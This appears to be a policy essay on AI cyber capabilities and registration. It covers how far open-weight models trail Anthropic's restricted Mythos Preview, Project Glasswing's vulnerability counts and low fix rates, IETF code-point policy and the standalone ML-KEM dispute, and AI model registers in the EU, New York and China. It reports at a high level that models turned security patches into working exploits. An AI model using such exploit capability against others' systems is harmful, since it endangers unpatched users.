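The measurements are also less precise than they look. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February, with nothing in between to compare against. If a tester matches an open-weight model to Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.6, the measured lag grows by three months. That choice accounts for the entire difference between AISI's low and high figures for GLM-5.2.

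The measured gap between developers also depends on which dates are compared. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If so, release dates make Z.ai look closer to its American rivals than it is, which matters a great deal for judging who leads in research. For defenders, release dates are the right ones to use, because an unreleased model doesn't help an outside maintainer fix anything.

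Despite these differences, most of the recent cyber estimates are between four and seven months, and the Mythos Preview comparison is consistent with them. The drop from AISI's earlier range suggests that head starts are getting shorter, but two open-weight models are weak evidence of a trend. AISI did not tune the models for its tests, so it may have slightly underestimated what the open-weight ones can do. Its simulated networks also had no active defenders, so the tests overstate the danger that both kinds of model pose to a well-defended company.

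### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on the day it announced Mythos Preview. The project's partners, which are companies and other organisations that maintain important software, could use the model to find flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports about 50 partners and more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May.

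The totals in October were much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 were rated high or critical. Anthropic published these numbers when it replaced Glasswing with a tiered access programme.

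The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but that is an extrapolation, and the partners who answered may have found more flaws than those who didn't. The figure could also count a flaw twice if two partners reported it in a component they both use. More importantly, Anthropic didn't say how many of these flaws the partners had fixed, and attackers can still exploit any that remain unfixed.

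Anthropic does publish figures on fixes for a different group of findings, those from its own scans of open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's figures for May, when it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of findings, which Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed since it began. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that on 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings, with 7,349 public and 217 fixed. Since 8 September, it had added 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes.

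VulnCheck calls this a staggering failure. The result is bad, but dividing 217 by 37,966 overstates the failure, because maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that in September Anthropic had marked only 2,096 of 26,153 findings as reported to a maintainer. There were 202 fixes at the time, or about one for every ten reports. The ledger also leaves out some fixes, since Garrity traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic's work, more than twice the number of fixes listed.

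Large partners may have done much better than volunteers. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla patched all 271 of its Firefox flaws, which is more fixes than the whole ledger shows after seven months. Mozilla pays engineers to work on Firefox and can release a new version whenever it needs to, unlike a volunteer who maintains a small library in the evenings. The ledger's fix rate is therefore not a reliable guide to the partners' 129,000, nor is Mozilla's rate a reliable guide to everyone else's.

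In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic asked people to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details of unfixed flaws secret, since attackers would read them too. But attackers would learn almost nothing from the number of fixes, and publishing it would settle most of this argument.

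### How much of this needed Mythos Preview

Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to have outperformed Mythos in several tests. Aisle sells a competing product, so its claim needs the same caution as Anthropic's, but the ledger offers some support for it. Findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which VulnCheck attributes to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports are waiting.

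Partners were more impressed. In one of several partner reports collected by Epoch AI, Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, though the model did not find any entirely new class of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks, but this included OpenAI's models as well.

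Mythos Preview had a much larger lead in developing exploits. In the first ExploitBench results, it reached the highest tier on 21 of the 41 flaws, counting runs in which a person gave it occasional hints. GPT-5.5, the next best model, reached it on two. So restricting Mythos Preview probably withheld little from people who only wanted to find flaws and a good deal from people who wanted working attacks, which is roughly what a developer would hope for.

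It also means that the greatest danger from GLM-5.3's arrival came from flaws that people already knew about. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and users remain vulnerable until they install it. They often take much longer to do that than the maintainer took to write the patch. In an Anthropic test, Mythos Preview turned eight of 18 recent Firefox security patches into working exploits without human help. In another Anthropic test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome, into an exploit with about $20 of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention.

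So far attackers seem to have made little use of Anthropic's findings. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 flaws. This may mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers used them, that the flaws were not very useful to attackers, or that nobody noticed the attacks.

### A worked illustration

A simple model shows how the head start and the speed of fixing work together. Suppose that defenders know about a set of flaws on the first day and fix half of those still open every h months. After a head start of L months, the share still unfixed is

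U = 2^(−L/h)

With L = 4.7, this gives about 34% if h is three months and 58% if h is six. Out of 1,000 flaws, about 340 would still be open in the first case and 580 in the second on the day anyone could download the capability. These values of h are illustrative, because nobody has published enough data to estimate the real one.

Only the ratio of L to h matters, so fixing flaws twice as fast has the same effect as a head start twice as long. A developer has little control over L, because the head start ends when some competitor decides to publish. It has more control over h, which it can reduce, for instance, by paying for engineers or sending a proposed patch with each report.

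Delays before the report also leave more flaws unfixed. If it takes two months to find a flaw, confirm it and tell the maintainer, only 2.7 months of the head start remain, and the unfixed share rises to 54% for h = 3 and 73% for h = 6. A shorter head start has a similar effect. The midpoint of AISI's range fell from 8 months in 2025 to 5.5 in 2026, which at h = 6 raises the unfixed share from 40% to 53%.

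Flaws aren't fixed at a steady rate. Browser makers can patch a serious flaw within days, while the owner of an old router may never patch one. A longer head start helps little with flaws that owners are slow to patch, and these could make up most of the flaws left after the first few months.

### Does a delay do any good?

Critics of restriction can cite these same figures in support of their view. Anthropic kept its model from the public, but a comparable one was free to download less than five months later, and most defenders had no access to such a model in the meantime. Z.ai made this argument when it launched GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, it said that advanced cyber defence tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not just to a few companies with closed models.

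The usual reply is that a delay has value if people use it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, made the general case in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argued that a frontier capability will usually spread as the cost of reproducing it falls, so governments and companies should not count on containing it. In her view, planning should start from the fact that restriction only delays this spread. Society can use the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she called an adaptation buffer, to strengthen its defences.

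Her argument supports restriction only to the extent that the people with access can fix the vulnerabilities. Mozilla could, and it used the time well. The many small projects that other software depends on had no access to the model and relied on Anthropic to scan their code and report what it found. In September, most of those findings were still unreported. The head start was mostly wasted for these projects, although Z.ai's alternative of giving everyone the tool at once would have given it to attackers on the same day.

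A longer delay would not have solved this by itself. By May, Anthropic had recognised that the limit was now how fast people could verify, report and patch flaws, rather than how fast anyone could find them. Some open-source developers asked it to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. In October Anthropic launched an opt-in scanning service for projects, which according to VulnCheck leaves more of the checking to maintainers. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. They had confirmed six, all of low severity, and had nine left to assess.

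## Does assigning an identifier endorse what it names?

Registering a model does not give defenders the extra months that withholding it can, and people may take the entry as a sign of approval. The engineers who keep the Internet's registries have faced this problem for decades. Their lists contain broken ciphers next to the ones that protect most web traffic, and they usually respond that giving something an identifier does not endorse its use.

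### Why protocols need numbers

When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the web server a list of the encryption methods it can use, and the server picks one. Each method is listed as a number. For example, 513 stands for ML-KEM-768. The browser and the server have to use 513 for the same method, even if the companies that wrote them have never been in contact. If one company used it for a method of its own, the two programs would misread each other's messages and the connection would fail.

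Engineers call such a number a code point. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the lists of code points for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer organisation that writes most of the Internet's technical standards. Despite its name, IANA is a record-keeping service. The non-profit organisation ICANN runs it under contract, and it follows instructions the IETF writes for each list.

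*Guidelines for Writing an IANA Considerations Section in RFCs* (Cotton, Leiba and Narten, 2017) explains how to write those instructions. Engineers usually call it RFC 8126, after its number in the Requests for Comments, a series that includes Internet standards, experiments, proposals and descriptions of single companies' products.

According to Cotton and colleagues, the main purpose of a registry is to avoid collisions, in which people use one number for incompatible things. A registry does this best when it lists everything in use, including things its keepers dislike. If IANA left out a bad protocol, somebody could later pick the same number for a good one, and the good one's users would suffer.

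### What each policy judges

Whoever creates a registry also chooses the policy for adding entries. Cotton and colleagues describe ten such policies. Private Use and Experimental Use set numbers aside for local arrangements and trials, and IANA doesn't record who uses them. Under Hierarchical Allocation, IANA hands part of the list to another administrator, as it does with top-level Internet domains. IESG Approval is a rarely used fallback. It lets the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the committee that approves IETF documents, admit an entry when the normal route is too slow. The other six range from lenient to strict, though Expert Review and Specification Required count as equally strict.

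| Policy | Who decides | What they judge |
|---|---|---|
| First Come First Served | IANA | Whether the request is well formed and doesn't duplicate an existing entry |
| Expert Review | An appointed expert | Whether the request is complete, works with other software and avoids conflicts |
| Specification Required | An appointed expert | The same, and whether a lasting public document is clear enough for others to build compatible software |
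| RFC Required | The managers of any part of the RFC series | Whether to publish the accompanying document as an RFC of any kind |
| IETF Review | The IETF community and the IESG | Whether the entry would harm compatibility or extend the protocol in a damaging way |
| Standards Action | The IETF community and the IESG | Whether the document belongs on the standards track or among the IETF's best current practices |

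First Come First Served involves almost no judgement. The applicant gives a contact and a brief description of the intended use, and Cotton and colleagues acknowledge that the policy "really has no filtering".

Under Expert Review, an expert in the subject checks mostly whether the request will work alongside everything else. If the registry's founders left no criteria, the expert should grant the number unless there is a compelling reason not to. Experts have refused requests because few numbers remained, because the documentation was too vague, or because an extension would have broken existing systems or harmed the protocol if many people had deployed it. That last reason comes closest to a judgement about danger, but the danger is to the protocol. None of the reasons that Cotton and colleagues list concerns how people might use a working protocol to harm others. They also write that experts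 should not normally be "gatekeepers" who make registrations difficult to obtain.

Approval matters much more under stricter policies. Under Standards Action, an applicant gets a number only if the IETF adopts the accompanying document as a standards-track specification or a best current practice, so the number does indicate IETF approval. Whether an identifier is an endorsement therefore depends on the policy behind it, and some registries mix policies. In the list of client certificate types for Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic, numbers 0 to 63 require Standards Action, 64 to 223 require a specification, and anyone may use 224 to 255 privately. An engineer who knows this can tell from the number how much scrutiny an entry had, but hardly anybody else could.

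Cotton and colleagues advise designers to choose the least strict policy that meets a registry's needs. They accept strict review where numbers are scarce, where a careless extension could damage the protocol, and where security depends on the entries, as with a list of acceptable cryptographic algorithms. The engineers responsible for TLS soon moved to less strict review.

### The cost of a strict gate

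A strict registration policy can't stop programmers from writing an unregistered number into their software, and some will do so if registration is slow or likely to fail. Cotton and colleagues warn that the registry then stops reflecting what is in use and becomes less valuable to everyone. When IANA learns of such a case, it can label the number "Known Unregistered Use" to warn programmers not to use it and to alert network operators who might see it in their traffic.

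In the late 2000s, engineers drafted a TLS extension called Extended Random, with the involvement of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The draft never became an RFC, and because TLS extensions needed IETF Review at the time, it never got a number. The security company RSA built the extension into some versions of its BSAFE encryption library anyway, using the number 40. Years later, the designers of TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, gave 40 to an essential part of the opening exchange. The cryptographer Matthew Green recounted in 2017 that the new version then failed in tests with some Canon printers, which contained BSAFE and interpreted 40 as Extended Random. The designers had to use another number.

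Extended Random was probably dangerous as well. In 2014, researchers found that it would make it much easier to exploit a suspected back door in Dual EC, a random number generator that BSAFE offered. The lack of an assigned number did not keep the extension out of the printers, and only hid the fact that 40 was taken from people who needed to know. The lack of an RFC may have done some good, though, since the extension never became common.

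Registries can reduce this cost with provisional entries, which people can obtain without giving complete information and which IANA can later upgrade, change or remove. Cotton and colleagues favour provisional entries where numbers are plentiful because they prevent collisions without seeming to endorse the mechanism.

### How TLS separates naming from recommending

By 2018 the IETF's TLS working group had concluded from experience that IETF Review was too strict. RFC 8447 lowered the requirement to Specification Required for extensions and for most cipher suites, which are combinations of encryption algorithms. Someone with a public document and an expert's agreement could now get a number for a cipher that the IETF had never studied. RFC 8447 therefore added a "Recommended" column to the registries so that programmers could see which entries the IETF supported.

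Salowey and Turner (2025), in *IANA Registry Updates for TLS and DTLS*, gave this column its current form. Their document, RFC 9847, defines three values:

- Y means that the IETF agrees the mechanism is fit for the purpose for which somebody defined it.
- N means that the IETF has not evaluated the mechanism and has made no statement about its suitability.
- D means that the IETF discourages the mechanism. The entry must include the reason or refer to it.

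An entry gets an N by default. Setting or removing a Y (a recommendation for) or a D (a recommendation against) requires Standards Action with expert review, or the approval of the IESG. A recommendation either way is therefore harder to get than a number.

RFC 9847 marks 26 TLS cipher suites, some of which don't encrypt anything, and 15 elliptic-curve groups with a "D" for "discouraged". They all keep their assigned numbers. This is sensible because old devices may still use them, and giving a number a second meaning could make connections to those devices fail, as happened with some printers.

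Salowey and Turner write that the expert's review of a request "should not be taken as an endorsement" of the mechanism. They also warn that the column can lag behind new attacks, so a programmer still has to check whether an algorithm marked Y is secure.

N is the least informative of the three. RFC 9847 allows it for a mechanism that nobody has examined, or for one that the IETF has deliberately left unrecommended because it suits only a few uses. In practice it also covers mechanisms that experts have examined at length and still disagree about. A programmer who sees an N has to read the references, and perhaps years of mailing-list posts, to find out which applies.

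### Describing a mechanism without adopting it

Publishing a specification is separate from assigning a number or recommending use. The IETF relied on this difference in RFC 2804, its May 2000 policy on wiretapping. Governments wanted telephone companies to be able to intercept calls, and as calls moved to the Internet, engineers asked whether the IETF should design its protocols to make this possible. The IETF decided not to consider wiretapping requirements when making or maintaining its standards, because those requirements differ from country to country and the extra machinery would make protocols more complex and therefore harder to secure. RFC 2804 also explains why the IETF took no moral position on wiretapping itself.

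RFC 2804 also favoured open descriptions of wiretapping mechanisms, including their known weaknesses, so that as many people as possible could review them. Cisco, which makes network equipment, published such a description in 2004 as RFC 3924, although the IETF had not adopted the design. The publication led to the kind of review RFC 2804 favoured when Tom Cross, a security researcher at IBM, used it in 2010 to point out ways an outsider might abuse the design.

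It is harder to know whether Cisco's customers understood the difference. *Not All RFCs are Standards*, an RFC from 1995, criticized a widespread belief that publication in the series amounts to some kind of recognition. People still make this mistake, although the IETF has been correcting it for more than 30 years.

### The dispute over standalone ML-KEM

The TLS working group's dispute in 2025 and 2026 over a method of agreeing on encryption keys was a hard test of the argument that assigning an identifier to something does not endorse it.

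To communicate privately, two computers need a shared secret, which they have to establish over a line that others can watch. For years, most web connections did this with elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. Nobody is known to have one, but an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it later. In August 2024 NIST standardised ML-KEM, which is meant to resist quantum computers. With ML-KEM, the browser creates a pair of keys and sends the server the public one. The server uses it to produce a secret and a locked copy, then returns the copy, which only the browser's private key can open.

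ML-KEM is new, so somebody might still find a flaw in its mathematics or, more probably, in a program that implements it. The usual precaution is a hybrid, most commonly X25519MLKEM768, in which the two computers carry out both an elliptic-curve exchange and an ML-KEM exchange and derive their keys from both results. An attacker who breaks only one exchange learns nothing useful. In the draft *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, Connolly (2026) specifies the standalone option, which leaves out the elliptic-curve exchange, and acknowledges that a hybrid stays secure as long as one of its components does.

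Lee (2026) wrote in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that the hybrid adds 32 bytes and less than a millisecond. Lee opposed the draft, but 32 bytes is the right size for one elliptic-curve public key and is small next to the 1,184 bytes of an ML-KEM-768 public key.

Some buyers ask for the standalone version. Bernstein (2026), a cryptographer who designed the elliptic-curve half of the common hybrid, quoted an NSA employee as writing that the agency was looking for products with standalone ML-KEM-1024. He also pointed out that the NSA's official guidance says hybrids "may be allowed or required" in some circumstances. A supplier that hopes for government contracts will probably give more weight to the employee's statement than to the guidance. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, adds that the standalone version has a smaller opening exchange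 and leaves buyers with one method to run instead of two.

#### Three last calls

The working group took up the draft in April 2025. Bernstein repeatedly appealed that decision, and the IESG answered his second appeal on 31 October (IESG, 2025). By early 2026, IANA had assigned the numbers 512, 513 and 514 to the three sizes of standalone ML-KEM, and programmers had written several implementations. The dispute was mainly about whether the IETF should also publish the specification as an RFC.

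Before a working group sends a document to the IESG, its chairs issue a last call for comments and judge whether there is rough consensus. They are supposed to consider how well people answered the objections, not just count supporters. The first last call had a deadline of 26 November 2025, and the chairs found no consensus to publish. The second ended on 27 February 2026, and Bernstein later listed 22 people who had objected to it. The third ran from 24 June to 8 July.

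By then people had begun to recruit supporters from outside. In a post to a separate cryptography mailing list, Lee described the third call as a vote. A reply in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* objected that a last call is not exactly a vote and that public campaigns for "knee-jerk" responses had substantially undermined it.

On 19 July the chairs declared rough consensus to publish. According to Ivezic, supporters outnumbered opponents overall, and the chairs put support at roughly seven in ten among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked how they had weighed the responses. Joseph Salowey, one of the chairs, replied that they would not release further analysis. Ivezic thinks the decision was defensible but criticises the counting, and that criticism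 seems right. The chairs had a good reason to give less weight to newcomers who had answered a campaign, but they should have explained whom the published fraction included.

The chairs agreed to copy RFC 9847's definition of N into the draft, next to the three entries marked N, so that readers of the specification would learn that the IETF had made no statement about suitability.

#### A stable reference

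Many supporters said they preferred the hybrid. In an exchange that Ladd (2026) quotes and answers, Viktor Dukhovni, who works on the OpenSSL encryption library, supported publication as a stable reference for a number that IANA had already assigned and several programs already used. OpenSSL leaves standalone ML-KEM off by default, and he expected no change after publication. A connection can use it only if someone enables it at both ends.

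Robert Relyea of Red Hat, a software company, agreed. He said some of his customers would want the standalone version whatever Red Hat recommended, and his team would build it with or without an RFC. He added that publication would merely give programmers instructions in case they had to build it. Ladd replied that the number alone was enough for that.

Ladd's answer has a practical weakness. A registry entry needs to point to something programmers can read, and so far this has been an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless someone renews it. The IETF's standard wording says it is inappropriate to cite such drafts except as work in progress. This matters to other standards bodies. O-RAN, which works on mobile networks, and the IEEE group responsible for Wi-Fi both asked the IETF to publish, and the mobile standards body 3GPP asked for stable references for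 its own work. Still, RFC 8126 accepts any public specification that people can expect to find long afterwards, not just an RFC, so another organisation could have published one.

Andrei Popov of Microsoft gave a different reason, that software companies tend to support RFCs rather than bare numbers or individual drafts (quoted in Wouters 2026). Wouters, an IETF area director writing as an individual, had once argued that a code point should be good enough for everyone, but he failed to get consensus and came to think the position could not work in practice. He also noted that the IETF had already published RFCs for many other algorithms, which made it harder to argue that the rest didn't need one. Refusing an RFC to one algorithm then looks like a verdict against it, even if the IETF doesn't intend one.

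#### An RFC as a seal of approval

Bernstein argued that typical readers would see an RFC as an IETF endorsement and that publication would lead to deployments that would not otherwise exist. He answered supporters who had pointed to the N in the registry by asking, "How many purchasing managers ever look at the IANA registry?" Lee also complained that the draft buried the N in its IANA section.

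Bernstein's objection also rests on his view of the technical risk. He expects new ML-KEM software to contain exploitable bugs, and thinks that for years these will matter more than quantum computers. The elliptic-curve half of a hybrid would protect users against many such bugs. He accuses supporters of giving inconsistent accounts of who would use the standalone version. When opponents raised the danger, one supporter answered that only the NSA would use it. Others recommended it for high-performance systems or mentioned that they had implemented it in Chrome. These were different people, so none of them necessarily contradicted themselves. But if the others are right, the first supporter can't dismiss the risk by saying that almost nobody will use the standalone version.

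Bernstein also cites another participant, who observed that IETF documents state on their first page that they represent the consensus of the IETF community. That wording would be particularly confusing here, because the definition of N beside the table of numbers would say that no consensus exists. Both statements would be true, since the first concerns publication and the second concerns the merits of the method, but a purchasing manager is unlikely to recognize that distinction.

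#### After 13 August

The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) invited comments from the whole IETF until 13 August on publishing the draft as an Informational RFC, a category that does not create a standard. In a September working copy, Connolly's specification was still an Internet-Draft intended for that category, and all three entries still had an N. The working copy does not show what the IESG decided, because a document remains a draft between IESG approval and publication.

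The IESG had been willing to publish in a similar case. Its *Document Action* (2026) of 8 July approved an Informational RFC on using ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant digital signature method, in TLS. Bernstein had objected to that document for the same reason, that it omitted the elliptic-curve layer.

By contrast, *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Stebila and colleagues, 2026), which specifies three hybrids, was published on the standards track in August. According to the IESG's approval notice, the main controversy was which of the three to recommend in the registry. The working group settled on a Y, meaning recommended, for X25519MLKEM768. The dispute suggests that even if purchasing managers don't care about the letter, engineers care a good deal.

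### When the distinction holds

The dispute involved three decisions. IANA had assigned the numbers, the IETF had to decide whether to publish the specification, and the IETF declined to recommend the specification's use by choosing N. The argument that identification is not endorsement is strong for the first decision. Companies were already using standalone ML-KEM, so if IANA had refused to assign it numbers, they would have picked their own and risked another collision like the one over number 40. The numbers also did little to promote the method, because hardly anyone outside the profession sees them.

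The argument is weaker for publication, as the supporters' own evidence shows. If Relyea is right, companies will build the standalone version anyway, and an RFC will help them build it correctly. For example, the draft requires a server to check the key it receives and forbids the reuse of certain random values. If Popov is right, some companies will add the option only because there is an RFC. Both are probably right about different companies. An RFC would then make existing products safer but also lead to new ones, and the IETF would be responsible for some use that a refusal would have prevented. Publishing can still be right, but the IETF needs to show that the benefits outweigh this extra use, and saying that publication is not endorsement doesn't show that.

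The effect of the status also depends on who reads it and where. The N works well for OpenSSL and Red Hat, whose engineers follow the discussion and keep the option off by default, so their users benefit without having heard of the registry. It works badly for a buyer who has only a list of required RFC numbers. Ivezic expects procurement officers to read "RFC" and stop, and advises auditors and system architects to consult the registry instead. This is good advice, but the IETF could do more by stating plainly on the first page that it does not recommend the method for general use. More people would see that statement than the definition the chairs added near the end.

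Buyers directly consult some registers, such as the legal registers that disclaim approval of the AI systems they list. These buyers are less expert than IANA's readers. The keeper of such a register can't count on engineers to turn a disclaimer into a safe default, so the disclaimer has to be visible wherever a buyer sees the entry or its number.

Relyea argued for publishing because people who insist on the standalone version should at least do it properly. That makes sense for encryption, where a correct implementation protects users better than a faulty one, but much less sense for a tool that attacks other people's computers, where clear instructions make the tool work better against its victims. A register can list such a tool without publishing instructions for building it, as IANA could have listed Extended Random without describing how it worked. The case for assigning an identifier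 therefore applies to dangerous capabilities more easily than the case for publishing a specification.

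## What do registration rules for AI models and agents establish?

A legal register can work as a gate because a state can fine a company for operating a model it never registered, whereas IANA can't stop a programmer from using a number it never assigned. How strong the gate is depends mostly on what a developer may do before the authority answers.

### What silence means

Under a notification duty, the developer tells the authority about a model and carries on without waiting for a reply. If the authority objects, it needs some other power, such as a recall order, to stop the model. Under a licence requirement, the developer can't start until the authority agrees.

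Registration can fall almost anywhere between notification and licensing. Sometimes the developer only has to submit a form, but sometimes it also needs a number that only the authority can issue. If the authority must issue a number to everyone who completes the form, it can delay a developer but not refuse one. If it can also reject a complete form because it objects to the product, the registration is really a licence.

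Under a few rules, an applicant may proceed if the regulator doesn't answer within a fixed time. Article 60 of the EU's AI Act applies this to companies that want to test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them. They may start testing if the national authority hasn't answered within 30 days, unless national law rules out tacit approval.

| Rule | Who files | What they record | When | What the public sees | May use start before acceptance? |
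|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Providers of high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them | Provider, purpose, a short account of how the system works, declaration of conformity | Before sale or first use | Most entries | Yes, after filing |
| EU notification | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Within two weeks | A list of models | Yes |
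| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Names, offices, owners, contacts | By 1 January 2027, then at least every two years | A list of developers | Yes, after filing and paying |
| China, algorithm filing | Services able to sway or mobilise the public | Provider, service, type of algorithm, self-assessment | Within ten working days of starting | Name, number and a summary | Yes, according to the text |
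| China, generative-AI filing | Generative services of the same sort | The algorithm filing plus a security assessment | Before launch, in practice | Model name and number | No, in practice |

### The EU and New York

The AI Act defines high-risk systems mostly by their use, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets credit. In most cases the provider checks its own system against the requirements, signs a declaration that the system complies and enters it in a database run by the European Commission. The Commission doesn't approve the entries. Police and border-control systems go into a section closed to the public. An AI system that writes exploits probably wouldn't appear in the database, because finding flaws in software isn't one of the listed uses.

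The notification duty is more likely to apply. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its general-purpose model has reached, or will reach, the threshold for "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument, but neither step delays a release. Under a separate procedure, the Commission can later require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

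New York's rule at first looks more like a licence, because no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, sets this requirement and also makes the developer pay its share of the regulator's costs. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the thresholds are more than 10^26 training operations for the model and more than $500 million in revenue the previous year for the developer and its affiliates.

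However, section 1428 has no step where an official accepts or rejects a statement. A developer can carry on once it has filed and paid, and the regulator must publish a list of those who have filed. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the regulator, an office called DIGIT within the Department of Financial Services, opened its registration portal on 10 November.

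A registration entry identifies the developer, its offices, its owners and a contact. A private company must name everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or has held one in the past five years. The section doesn't require developers to state what the model can do, although DIGIT may require more information. Developers have to describe risks in other documents. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) lists a published safety framework, a transparency report before each new model, and a quarterly summary of catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models.

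Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, members of the public can also report suspected incidents. Because developers are registered, DIGIT will know whom to contact if an outsider reports an attack that a developer hasn't mentioned.

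The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only for specified failures such as misleading statements and missing incident reports. Infobae reports that a spokeswoman gave no details of how the state would act against companies that don't register. Large developers will probably register anyway, since filing costs little and their absence from a public list would be embarrassing.

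StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed stronger version of the law that would require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing power that AI companies use. The licenses would cover auditors rather than models, but a limit on computing power could stop a developer from training a model at all. Nothing in section 1428 does that once the developer has filed.

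### China's two filings

China's rules on recommendation algorithms apply to services that can influence or organise many people, a broad category usually translated as services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide to the filings, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, quotes the filing deadline of ten working days after the service starts. The provider submits a self-assessment and drafts the text that the public will see.

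Under Article 25 of those rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) then has 30 working days to issue a number if the materials are complete, or to explain what is missing. As written, the process registers algorithms after their use begins and leaves the CAC little room to judge their merit. Providers of "deep synthesis", meaning generated text, images and sound, must file in the same way. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* records 487 newly filed algorithms in the August 2024 batch.

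Generative AI faces a stricter process. Since August 2023, a public-facing generative service of this sort has needed both a security assessment and the algorithm filing. The Guangzhou guide calls the result a filing for going online. The provincial office forwards the application to the CAC, which publishes a number once the model has passed. A company that only calls an already filed model through an API completes a separate registration instead.

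The assessment tests how the model behaves. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued guidance that a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Limiting both under-refusal and over-refusal is unusual in a legal test. But the forbidden questions are mainly about political and social content, so a model could pass and still write exploits on request.

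In practice, companies wait for their filing number before they launch. Baidu and Zhipu (now Z.ai) opened their chatbots to the general public on 31 August 2023, after completing the process. Other companies can also make a filing a condition of doing business. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, by the lawyers Xie and Zhao (2023), describes how a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps that July because they lacked the permits needed to operate in China. The store cited a permit from the industry ministry, not the CAC, but the developers still lost their customers.

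### Registration without approval

US medical-device law has long distinguished registration from approval. Companies that make devices must register their establishments with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but under 21 CFR 807.39, registration "does not in any way denote approval of the establishment or its products" (GPO, 2014). CustomsMobile's copy of the rule, *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration or to registration number*, had the same wording when checked in February 2026.

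The next sentence of the rule matters more because it restrains the company that would profit from the confusion, whereas the IETF's N helps only a reader who looks it up. The FDA treats any representation that creates an impression of official approval because a company is registered or has a number as illegal misbranding. eCFR's *What restrictions pertain to the use of the NDC?* sets out a similar rule for the numbers that identify drugs, and another covers the registration of blood establishments.

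According to Goodwin's *Avoiding misbranding* (2022), companies displayed registration certificates that looked like government documents, and some of these carried a disclaimer of FDA approval. The FDA still considered those certificates misleading because their wording, design and placement made the disclaimer easy to overlook.

The FDA's disclaimer is believable partly because the agency reviews many devices separately before sale. Someone who learns that registration isn't approval can look for the result of that review. New York has no such review for frontier models, so even a buyer who understands what registration means must rely mostly on the developer's own reports. Section 1428 also has no equivalent of the misbranding rule, though adding one would cost the state very little.

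The CAC has also disclaimed approval. In its 2019 notice on the first blockchain services to complete filing, it said that filing only recorded information about a service and was not recognition of the organisation or its products, and that nobody could use it for commercial purposes. Yet people readily treat its AI lists as approvals. For example, Digital Policy Alert's *Published Third CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* describes the CAC as having "authorised" the algorithms in its January 2024 batch.

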